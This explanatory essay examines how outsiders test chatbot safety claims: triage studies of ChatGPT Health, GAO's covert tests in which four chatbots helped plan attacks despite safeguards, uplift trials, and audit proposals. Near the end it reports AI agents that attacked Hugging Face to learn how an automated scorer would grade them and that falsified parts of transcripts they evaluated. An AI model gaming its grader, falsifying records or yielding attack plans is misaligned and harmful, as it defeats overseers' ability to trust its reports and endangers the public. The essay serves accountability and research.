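OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it would tell people with emergencies to go to hospital. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* that February, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

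The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 conversations. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four lettered options: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians on the team had set the correct answers using published guidelines.

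In 33 of the 64 emergency conversations (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It also made the opposite mistake with 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home, telling them to see a doctor.

The 52% comes from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In one asthma conversation, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's flare had persisted after several doses from an inhaler, but treated her ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. It missed none of the 16 ketoacidosis cases that gave only symptoms, but five of the 16 that included test results.

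When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 conversations right. If they had pooled all six scenarios, the share of missed emergencies would have been 17%. The miss rate therefore depends on the mix of emergencies tested, and nobody knows the mix among real users.

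OpenAI welcomed the research but said people don't typically use ChatGPT Health this way. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argued that the chatbot is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. This objection has some force, because the test's instructions were to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even "if you would normally ask clarifying questions". OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse Today.

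The journal's reviewers had raised similar objections before publication. One wrote that there was no evidence the vignettes resembled real consumers' questions, and that people in a true emergency were more likely to call 911. Another thought that ChatGPT Health might hedge more if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other conditions. They also argued that their vignettes were a best case, because real patients leave things out and describe symptoms unclearly, so the true error rate was probably at least as high. But they conceded that only a test with natural messages could settle this.

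The point about 911 is weaker than it seems because the people with a reason to ask a chatbot are those who aren't sure they are having an emergency. People who are sure may well call an ambulance. For example, an asthma patient who can still talk is a more likely user of ChatGPT Health than someone having a stroke.

After seeing the extra results, the second of these reviewers concluded that ChatGPT Health seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also doubted that the researchers had really tested it 960 times, because most of the variations barely changed its answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 1,200 replies to 60 prompts have the same weakness. The one variation that did matter for ChatGPT Health was a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. In cases where two neighbouring answers were acceptable, this raised the share of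 changed answers from 3% to 13%, though only about half of all the changed answers were toward less urgent care.

The researchers also tested a banner that directs users to a crisis line. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The banner appeared in 17% of conversations in which someone had active suicidal thoughts and described a method, and in 24% of those with active thoughts but no method, but all the banners in each group came from a single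 scenario.

But the inconsistency is clear, and OpenAI's argument about conversation does little to excuse it. Someone who has just described suicidal thoughts shouldn't have to answer more questions before seeing a crisis line.

Mount Sinai says that about 40 million people a day were using the tool within weeks of its release. That figure probably covers health questions across all of ChatGPT, because OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the general US launch to July 23 and mentions feedback from early testers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested an early version, so their results may not describe the one most Americans can now use.

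### Did the forced answer cause the failures?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney examined whether the exam's format caused the triage failures. They first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. On an asthma case, two Gemini models and GPT-5.2 each chose the emergency department in at most six of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models got the case right in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that the test format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

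The researchers then ran the original 60 vignettes on six models, and the results no longer supported such a simple conclusion. They presented the same medical facts in four formats. A doctor checked that rewriting the vignettes in a patient's voice had not changed the facts or the urgency.

| Wording and answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 82% | 17% |
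| Original wording, free answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84% | 21% |

Letting the models answer freely raised the share of missed emergencies, so the forced letter can't explain the original failures in general. The 50% is close to the 52% from New York but doesn't clearly confirm it, because every one of those misses was advice to see a doctor the same day. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told patients to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. The scale has no option for "today", so the two judge models that scored the answers filed this advice under "within 24–48 hours".

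Whether such advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. A doctor on the Sydney team read two of these answers and considered both safe. The same doctor disagreed with the New York team's view that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department. Both teams relied on their own members for these judgments, so an outside panel of emergency physicians would be a better judge.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia. The New York team logged ChatGPT Health's model as a version of GPT-5 mini, and several of the models tested in Sydney were larger. The Sydney researchers also left out the variations in race, gender and circumstances. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes without those variations, and that 25% is a fairer comparison with the Sydney team's 17% than the 52% is. But four vignettes from two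 scenarios are too few for either team to say much about emergencies in general.

The free answers give some support to OpenAI's argument. About 60% made urgent advice depend on something the model didn't yet know, such as a blood-sugar reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. In real use the patient could reply, which might change the advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues never sent a second message either, and they call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment in this research. OpenAI could easily run one on ChatGPT Health, and it would be more convincing than pointing out that the New York test had only one turn.

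### Real people with a chatbot

Conversation helps only if people give the chatbot the facts it needs and follow its advice. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of nearly 1,300 people in Britain, also published in *Nature Medicine*. The study used ten scenarios about common health problems. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling their family doctor or going to hospital. According to Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University*, three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth had no assigned chatbot.

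The models do very well on medical exams by themselves. But people who used them identified a relevant condition in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. That was no better than the control group, who could use any other method, including an ordinary internet search. The subheading of the Oxford release makes a stronger claim, that chatbots are "less helpful than search engines". Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that participants often left out relevant information, misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

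The participants weren't ill, and people who are frightened by their own symptoms may describe them more or less carefully than the participants did. The three models are also old now. A newer model might ask better questions, but it would still depend on the user's answers.

### Whether realism helps the developers' case

A more realistic test can make a chatbot look better or worse, though developers usually bring up realism to defend their products. A chatbot looks better when the sample includes ordinary conversations, because most of them are harmless. This is a fair reply to the claim that half of all ChatGPT's answers are dangerous, but it doesn't address what happens to users who do raise a dangerous subject.

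In those dangerous conversations, realistic users may make the results worse. Bean and colleagues' participants left out facts that a written vignette would have supplied, which supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' view that their own test was a best case. In the Sydney experiment, models that had to answer with a letter scored slightly higher when the prompts were rewritten in a patient's informal wording. The rewritten prompts kept all the original facts, so missing information is probably a bigger danger in real use than informal wording.

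Doctors ask patients about details they leave out, which weakens any claim by a developer that it can't be blamed for what users omit. OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT Health depends on the chatbot asking too, but how often chatbots do this varies a lot between products. In the Sydney experiment, Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its free answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17%. ChatGPT for Teens asked one in 13% of its replies to Common Sense Media's most serious prompts. How often a chatbot asks questions is therefore relevant when its developer argues that outsiders should have tested a conversation.

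### Long conversations

Real conversations can also last much longer than most tests, so Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with extended conversations as well as single messages. They used teenage accounts where the companies offered them. In November 2025, Common Sense Media reported that "safety guardrails weakened over time", even in chatbots that usually responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide.

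The testers called one common failure "missed breadcrumbs": a chatbot overlooked warning signs spread over several messages. One tester, playing a girl called Lakeesha, described symptoms of psychosis and later said she had invented a tool that predicted the future. Gemini called this "incredibly intriguing" and asked how the tool worked. When she said that only she received the tool's messages, Gemini agreed that her ability was "unique and profound".

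Chatbots could also identify a problem and then drop it. After a tester mentioned throwing up after meals, Meta AI correctly raised the possibility of disordered eating. When the tester said it was only an upset stomach, Meta AI switched to discussing digestive problems. A test that ended after the first reply would have counted the exchange as a success.

Claude was better at responding to warning signs throughout a conversation. One tester described a large tattoo she had got on impulse, trouble concentrating and a sudden plan to leave school. Claude connected the three, expressed more concern as the conversation went on and repeatedly urged her to talk to a counsellor. When Meta AI was told of a similar plan to take a semester off, it replied, "Where do you think you will go first?" These examples suggest that chatbots don't inevitably miss warning signs in long conversations. Anthropic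 could object that its terms require users to be over 18, so Claude has no teenage mode to test, but some teenagers will use it anyway.

It is less clear that length itself caused the decline, because the long conversations were also more difficult. The single messages were clear and explicit, while in the long conversations the symptoms emerged gradually and the testers hinted at them. Failures would also add up over many replies, as they do over repeated attempts, even if the safeguards stayed equally strong throughout.

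A tester could separate these explanations by sending the same explicit message at the start of some conversations and after 50 harmless exchanges in others. If the chatbot did worse in the second group, length would be the likely cause. If it did equally well in both, its weakness would be in recognising hints, which a developer could test without long conversations.

OpenAI says very few teenagers use ChatGPT for hours at a stretch, so a problem that affected only those teenagers would barely change an average over all conversations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether distress is more common among them. OpenAI could show whether it is by publishing its rates of distress and of bad replies separately for long and short conversations.

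## What the chatbot adds to the danger

If a chatbot tells a man planning violence something he would have found in a library the same day, it has broken its developer's policy without making him more dangerous. To find out whether a chatbot adds to the danger, researchers have to measure its uplift, the difference between what people achieve with it and without it.

Suppose 100 people attempt a difficult task with a chatbot and 12 succeed, while 8 of another 100 succeed using only books and a search engine. The chatbot's uplift is four percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase in the success rate. Researchers can also measure uplift as time saved or as better work. They need the second group for any of these measures, because they can't tell from the 12 successes alone how many people would have succeeded without the chatbot.

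Grading the chatbot's answers can't replace this comparison, because counting harmful answers can rank chatbots in the wrong order. A chatbot that answers every dangerous question might provide no uplift if the answers were already easy to find, while one that refuses them all might provide a lot by helping with ordinary laboratory problems that look harmless.

The size of the uplift depends on what the second group is allowed to use, and developers have chosen different baselines. Suppose each year's model makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the previous year's did. After three years, people are 2.7 times as likely to succeed as at the start, but a developer that compares each new model with last year's will report only 1.4 each time. Two companies with equally capable models could also each truthfully say that their own model adds nothing, because people could use the other company's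 instead.

Chatbots may also change how many people try. If *A*₀ people would attempt an attack without chatbots, each with a probability *p*₀ of succeeding, and *A*₁ people would attempt one with chatbots, each with a probability *p*₁, then:

extra successful attacks = *A*₁ × *p*₁ − *A*₀ × *p*₀

If 100 people each try an attack with a 1% chance of success, one succeeds on average. If chatbots raise the chance to 1.4% and encourage another 50 people to try, the average rises to 2.1. An experiment that gives volunteers a task can estimate the increase from 1% to 1.4%, but not how many more people would try.

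### GAO's covert tests

The best-known dispute about uplift followed the Government Accountability Office's tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO dated its report (GAO-27-108814) October 16, 2026, and released it to the public on November 18.

GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four of the most widely used American chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators tested the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They tested each chatbot once,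 according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Within 12 hours, all four chatbots had suggested a method and a location, and three had suggested when to attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The investigators then put the plans together from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience.

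GAO checked the plans by doing further research, visiting sites and consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander who said the devices would detonate. It judged the plans "largely viable", but it didn't test every instruction. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a lower standard than whether the attack would succeed.

The plans contained some mistakes. One map put roads in the wrong place, and one plan overlooked high walls around its target, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said the two chatbots that designed bombs were "free of hallucinations", according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. But IBTimes UK reports that one date proposed in the bomb plans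 didn't match a scheduled event, so Walsh was presumably talking about the technical instructions. Few attackers could ask a bomb squad commander to check their work, so most would find it harder than GAO did to tell sound advice from errors.

GAO didn't need a baseline to conclude that the companies' safeguards had failed, but it also made claims about uplift. It wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, but that the chatbots had completed in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months". It added that chatbots could raise ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up. Nobody at GAO planned the same attacks with only a search engine, so these last two claims are the investigators' opinions.

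### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously. It objected to the missing baseline and to comparisons between chatbots that had faced different scenarios. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms. On the missing baseline, GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

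That reply doesn't account for GAO's claim about speed. The summary at the top of GAO's web page says the chatbots produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Anthropic is right that the tests can't support this claim, but its objection doesn't affect GAO's other conclusion, that the safeguards failed.

A small experiment might have been enough to test the claim about speed. GAO could have given five teams a chatbot and another five only a search engine, then asked experts to grade the plans without knowing which team wrote each one. If the difference is between hours and weeks, all five chatbot teams, and no others, should finish within 12 hours. If the chatbots made no difference and exactly five of the ten teams finished in time, the chance that those five would be the chatbot teams is one in 252.

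The complaint about too few trials is only partly convincing. One success on one chatbot is little evidence of how often that chatbot would fail, but GAO succeeded on all four chatbots. If the tests had been interchangeable, the probability of four successes would be below 5% unless investigators like these succeeded at least 47% of the time. The tests weren't really interchangeable, so the 47% figure is rough, but the result seems unlikely to be just bad luck for the companies.

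The result applies to people with similar skills, though. Hassan said a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours, but GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A novice might need much longer or give up. But a novice might also need much longer without a chatbot, so a chatbot could help even a slow novice a lot.

Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings. In an October letter, it asked GAO for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results", according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, and OpenAI received enough to review hundreds of responses. GAO had good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but much less reason to keep them from a company trying to fix its own product.

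### OpenAI's count and its replay

OpenAI argued that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. It also said ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer responses. GAO pointed to further information in the description of its methods and said ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

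OpenAI has a point, because a plan that professional investigators assembled from several sources isn't simply "generated by AI", as GAO called it. The more the investigators contributed, the less the plan shows about uplift. But GAO's results record whether each chatbot suggested the method and the location, so only the source of the remaining details is uncertain. GAO could have reduced that uncertainty without publishing anything dangerous by stating how many of each plan's steps came from the chatbot.

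One company told GAO that about a third of the chatbot's responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. FedScoop doesn't name the company, but the number fits OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" said Walsh, who was unimpressed and added that GAO still got the information it was after.

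OpenAI said three of the 325 responses fell short of its policies. If the other 322 complied, ChatGPT followed those policies 99.1% of the time, but the exercise still gave GAO what it wanted. A percentage of responses is a poor measure of safety here because an attacker doesn't need most of the replies to be useful. Some of the 322 acceptable replies may also have contributed to the plan, since innocuous facts can help someone who is already planning harm.

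OpenAI said that when it replayed the requests on GPT-6 Astra, the newer model refused the ones that had produced the three bad responses. GAO didn't verify the replay.

Even a verified replay would be weaker evidence than a new test. GAO's investigators wrote their later messages in response to what the older model had said, and they would have written different ones in response to Astra's refusals. The replay suggests that the old conversation no longer works, but it can't show whether the same investigators would fail if they started again.

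### Google and SpaceXAI

Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. It also cited its policy against generating content that enables real-world harm and said it expected users to follow it, but expecting users to follow a policy gives little protection against terrorists.

SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, including Grok's training and moderation, in ways that would "significantly raise the barrier" to attack planning. It also argued that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company treats as lower-risk than free or foreign ones. Those accounts were a fair test of how Grok treats a paying American customer. A company can reasonably watch some accounts more closely than others, but it can't assume that an attacker will be anonymous or far away. Authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida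 and Canada, according to ABC News.

Anthropic and OpenAI also said their products had improved since the spring. All four companies could be right, but later improvements don't change what GAO found in the versions people were using at the time or show how much uplift those versions provided.

The cases in Florida and Canada don't measure uplift either, because nobody knows what the gunmen would have done without a chatbot. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Their failure could mean that the model added little, that its safeguards worked, or that building missiles is too hard for most people even with good advice.

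### A biology trial with a control group

To measure uplift properly, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot. The two groups should otherwise differ only by luck. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use large language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Both groups worked on biology tasks involving "dual-use" skills, which are useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon.

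Hong and colleagues call their trial the largest public one of its kind. They registered their plan in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before they learned who had been in which group, and had the results judged independently. These precautions make it harder for researchers to favour the answer they want, whether they hope to find danger or safety.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The language models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

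But nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from the completion rate falling by more than three quarters to it almost tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

The individual tasks provide more information because more people completed them. Hong and colleagues estimated that someone with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.6, so the models might have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. The estimate also calls for caution because the researchers made it after seeing the main result.

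A 1.4-fold gain per task could compound over a long project. Suppose a novice must complete three independent tasks and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If a chatbot raises each chance to 70%, the chance of completing all three rises to about 34%, nearly three times as high. The trial found no sign of such a gain in the core sequence, but it was too small to rule one out.

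The results are also hard to apply to later models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A newer model might explain a failed experiment better or notice that a beginner has misunderstood a step. But if novices fail mainly because of poor technique at the bench, a newer model might not help them much more. The trial can't show which is more likely, so neither developers nor critics can use it to settle whether a 2026 model is safe.

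The trial also doesn't cover every kind of attacker. The participants had to do the laboratory work themselves, but someone with money could hire people who already have the skills. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), companies will now do some laboratory work to order, and chatbots can help coordinate it. An attacker who relies on others might benefit more from help with planning than with laboratory work.

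### Developers' judgements about biological weapons

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm. However, it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, which was the most serious level of danger it had defined.

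This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, because Anthropic was describing a newer model and a different kind of user. An expert may get more from a chatbot than a beginner does, even though she needs it less, because she can ask precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and carry out good advice. A trial with novices can't show whether Anthropic is right about experts.

Anthropic's statement also covers only what Mythos 5 could add if it had no safeguards. The danger from a product depends on both how much the model could add and how often its safeguards would fail. GAO tested whether safeguards held but didn't measure what the chatbots added. Its results shouldn't be combined with Anthropic's statement, because GAO tested earlier models on bombs and the electrical grid.

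Critics also question developers' biology tests. Frontier models beat experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues object that such benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or what happens when someone tries to follow a procedure in a real laboratory. They credit part of this argument to Ho and Berg (2025). Benchmarks also don't show whether a novice would know what to ask, or could use the answer during weeks of complicated work.

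Their own trial supports this criticism, and so does the British study in which chatbots that did well on medical exams didn't help people make better decisions. A developer that reports only a high benchmark score may therefore overstate the danger from novices. A benchmark can also understate the danger from skilled people, because its fixed questions may not cover some of the ways they would use the model.

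Some scientists are alarmed by chatbots' answers. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has spent years testing AI systems, said some chatbots had given detailed answers combining scientific knowledge with strategic planning, according to SFist. Esvelt is well qualified to judge whether an answer is correct, but his expertise makes it harder to tell how useful it would be to a beginner, because he can fill in steps that a beginner wouldn't notice were missing.

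Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said biological weapons worry him most because they could be so destructive and are so hard to defend against. Even a small uplift could matter a great deal if it led to one more successful attack. That is a good reason for a developer to add safeguards before it has proof of uplift, but not to treat the uplift as proven. A developer that warns about its own model may also be advertising it, as critics said of Anthropic's cybersecurity claims.

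Anthropic's criticism of GAO also applies to Anthropic's own judgement. "Significant" help for a well-resourced group has to mean help beyond what that group's scientists, software and other AI models already provide. This would be very difficult to measure directly, because researchers cannot run a randomised trial on real weapons programmes. They could instead give two groups of trained biologists a harmless project about as difficult as weapons work, let only one group use Mythos 5, and compare how far each group got.

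## Who can check a developer's claim

Outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, or OpenAI's estimate that bad replies in sensitive conversations fell by 65%, without that company's help. They can check claims like these in several ways, from grading a company's published documents to demanding its records in court, but these methods vary a great deal in what they can confirm.

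### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The institute collected model cards, research papers and benchmark results, and sent each company a questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

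Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI (the maker of Grok) failed. The letters can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when a C+ starts at 2.3. Assuming all seven reviewers graded OpenAI, it would have kept its C+ if one of them had marked it a step higher throughout. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

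The index also depends on what companies disclose. Only five companies answered the questionnaire, and they took the top five places. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer, but answering may also have raised their grades. A company could improve its score without changing its chatbot by taking part in the survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, because both are among the ten indicators of information sharing.

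Reviewers working this way can confirm that a company has published a safety framework or used outside testers, and notice when it weakens a promise. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger limits. But they can't confirm that an unpublished test was any good, and the index can't show whether OpenAI's 65% is right or why parents didn't receive alerts.

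### Government testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after their release. The institute would work with the companies on evaluation, and with its British counterpart, AISI, to suggest safety improvements, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute.

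These arrangements are voluntary, and the results go first to the company. FedScoop mentions no duty to publish them. Outside evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, so readers rarely know who decided what to release. AISI has published detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic chose which of the institute's findings on Opus 5 to include in its system card. If an institute finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it before release, both may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but the public then can't tell whether the model passed easily or needed urgent repairs.

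Government testing did more than any other kind of check to settle the argument over Mythos Preview, because AISI had access to the model, the expertise to test it, and an earlier model to compare it with. An institute like AISI could also compare chatbots with a search engine, which the GAO tests did not do. Government testing is less suited to the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, which is about the product's alerts rather than what the model can do.

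### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed that outsiders examine AI companies roughly as accountants audit a company's finances. Under this proposal, which they call frontier AI auditing, independent experts with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The researchers define "frontier" AI as general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the most capable systems.

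The researchers want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer might submit its safest model while its staff use a riskier one internally, or loosen a filter the day after the audit. The researchers describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
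|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the API, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
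| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any decision or process; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

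AAL-1 would resolve some of the earlier disputes. McGill's researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's app did better than its API because it had extra safeguards or because it used a different model. An auditor who could switch the filters on and off for each model could find out. But AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, so they couldn't do much to check OpenAI's 65%. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and look for signs that it had published only the favourable results. They would also read its release checklists, and in spring 2025 they might have noticed from these that OpenAI hadn't tested ChatGPT for sycophancy.

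An audit also has to cover the right dangers. The researchers' scope includes self-harm, emotional dependence and AI-induced psychosis. By their comparison, two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave these dangers out, and the EU's code of practice covers them only in part. An auditor who checked OpenAI against the two state laws could give it a clean report without examining anything Common Sense Media complained about.

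### Objections to auditing

The researchers estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They argue that the level of an audit should match the danger, and that automation may lower the price. They acknowledge that if audits stay voluntary, careful companies will bear costs that careless ones avoid, and suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy.

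Paying for an audit also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can hire someone else next year. The researchers cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. They propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company and stopping audit firms from relying too heavily on one client. They admit that an auditor might still soften a report to keep future work, so they want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't involve the audited company. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms.

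To protect developers' secrets, the researchers propose on-site work and secure testing systems, much as Casper and colleagues did. The secure systems have so far handled only small models that nobody uses commercially. For the same reason, the public would get only a summary that the auditor has certified as fair, while the company's board and some regulators would get the full report.

Finally, the methods are immature. There are no accepted, detailed criteria for a frontier AI audit, and the researchers describe AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. They argue that pilot audits would improve the methods, and that auditors should keep their goals fixed while updating their techniques. This is a good argument for starting audits, but not for relying on the early results. People often believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, though auditors don't claim this,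 and they could easily misread an AAL-1 audit the same way. The researchers want every report to state its level, but that will help only readers who know what the levels mean.

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report from that year on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the researchers count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique by an internal team, and staff answered METR's questions in writing and in interviews. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published an original and an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update anticipated. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known which parts METR had questioned.

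### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to investigate at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team spent six days there and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

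Nobody could have established the motive from the attack alone, but these records suggest that the agents were mainly trying to work out how an automated scorer would grade their test, not to steal the answers. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Even a tester with full access to a company's logs may therefore have to check whether they are accurate.

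OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates and left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to fix the problem. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, except where noted.

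METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, which is within the estimated price range for an entire AAL-1 audit. It also admitted that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but an investigator who depends on developers for future invitations has a conflict of interest even if it is unpaid.

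OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit by METR's team. It invited the team back to clarify how it had built the datasets, and again after METR's second draft noted that the data were incomplete. Without those return visits, METR would have based its report on fewer transcripts.

A similar visit would probably explain the missing parental alerts, which involve just over a dozen test accounts rather than more than a thousand agents. The investigators would need much broader access to find out how often alerts fail for real families.

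### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea for OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and could publish assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

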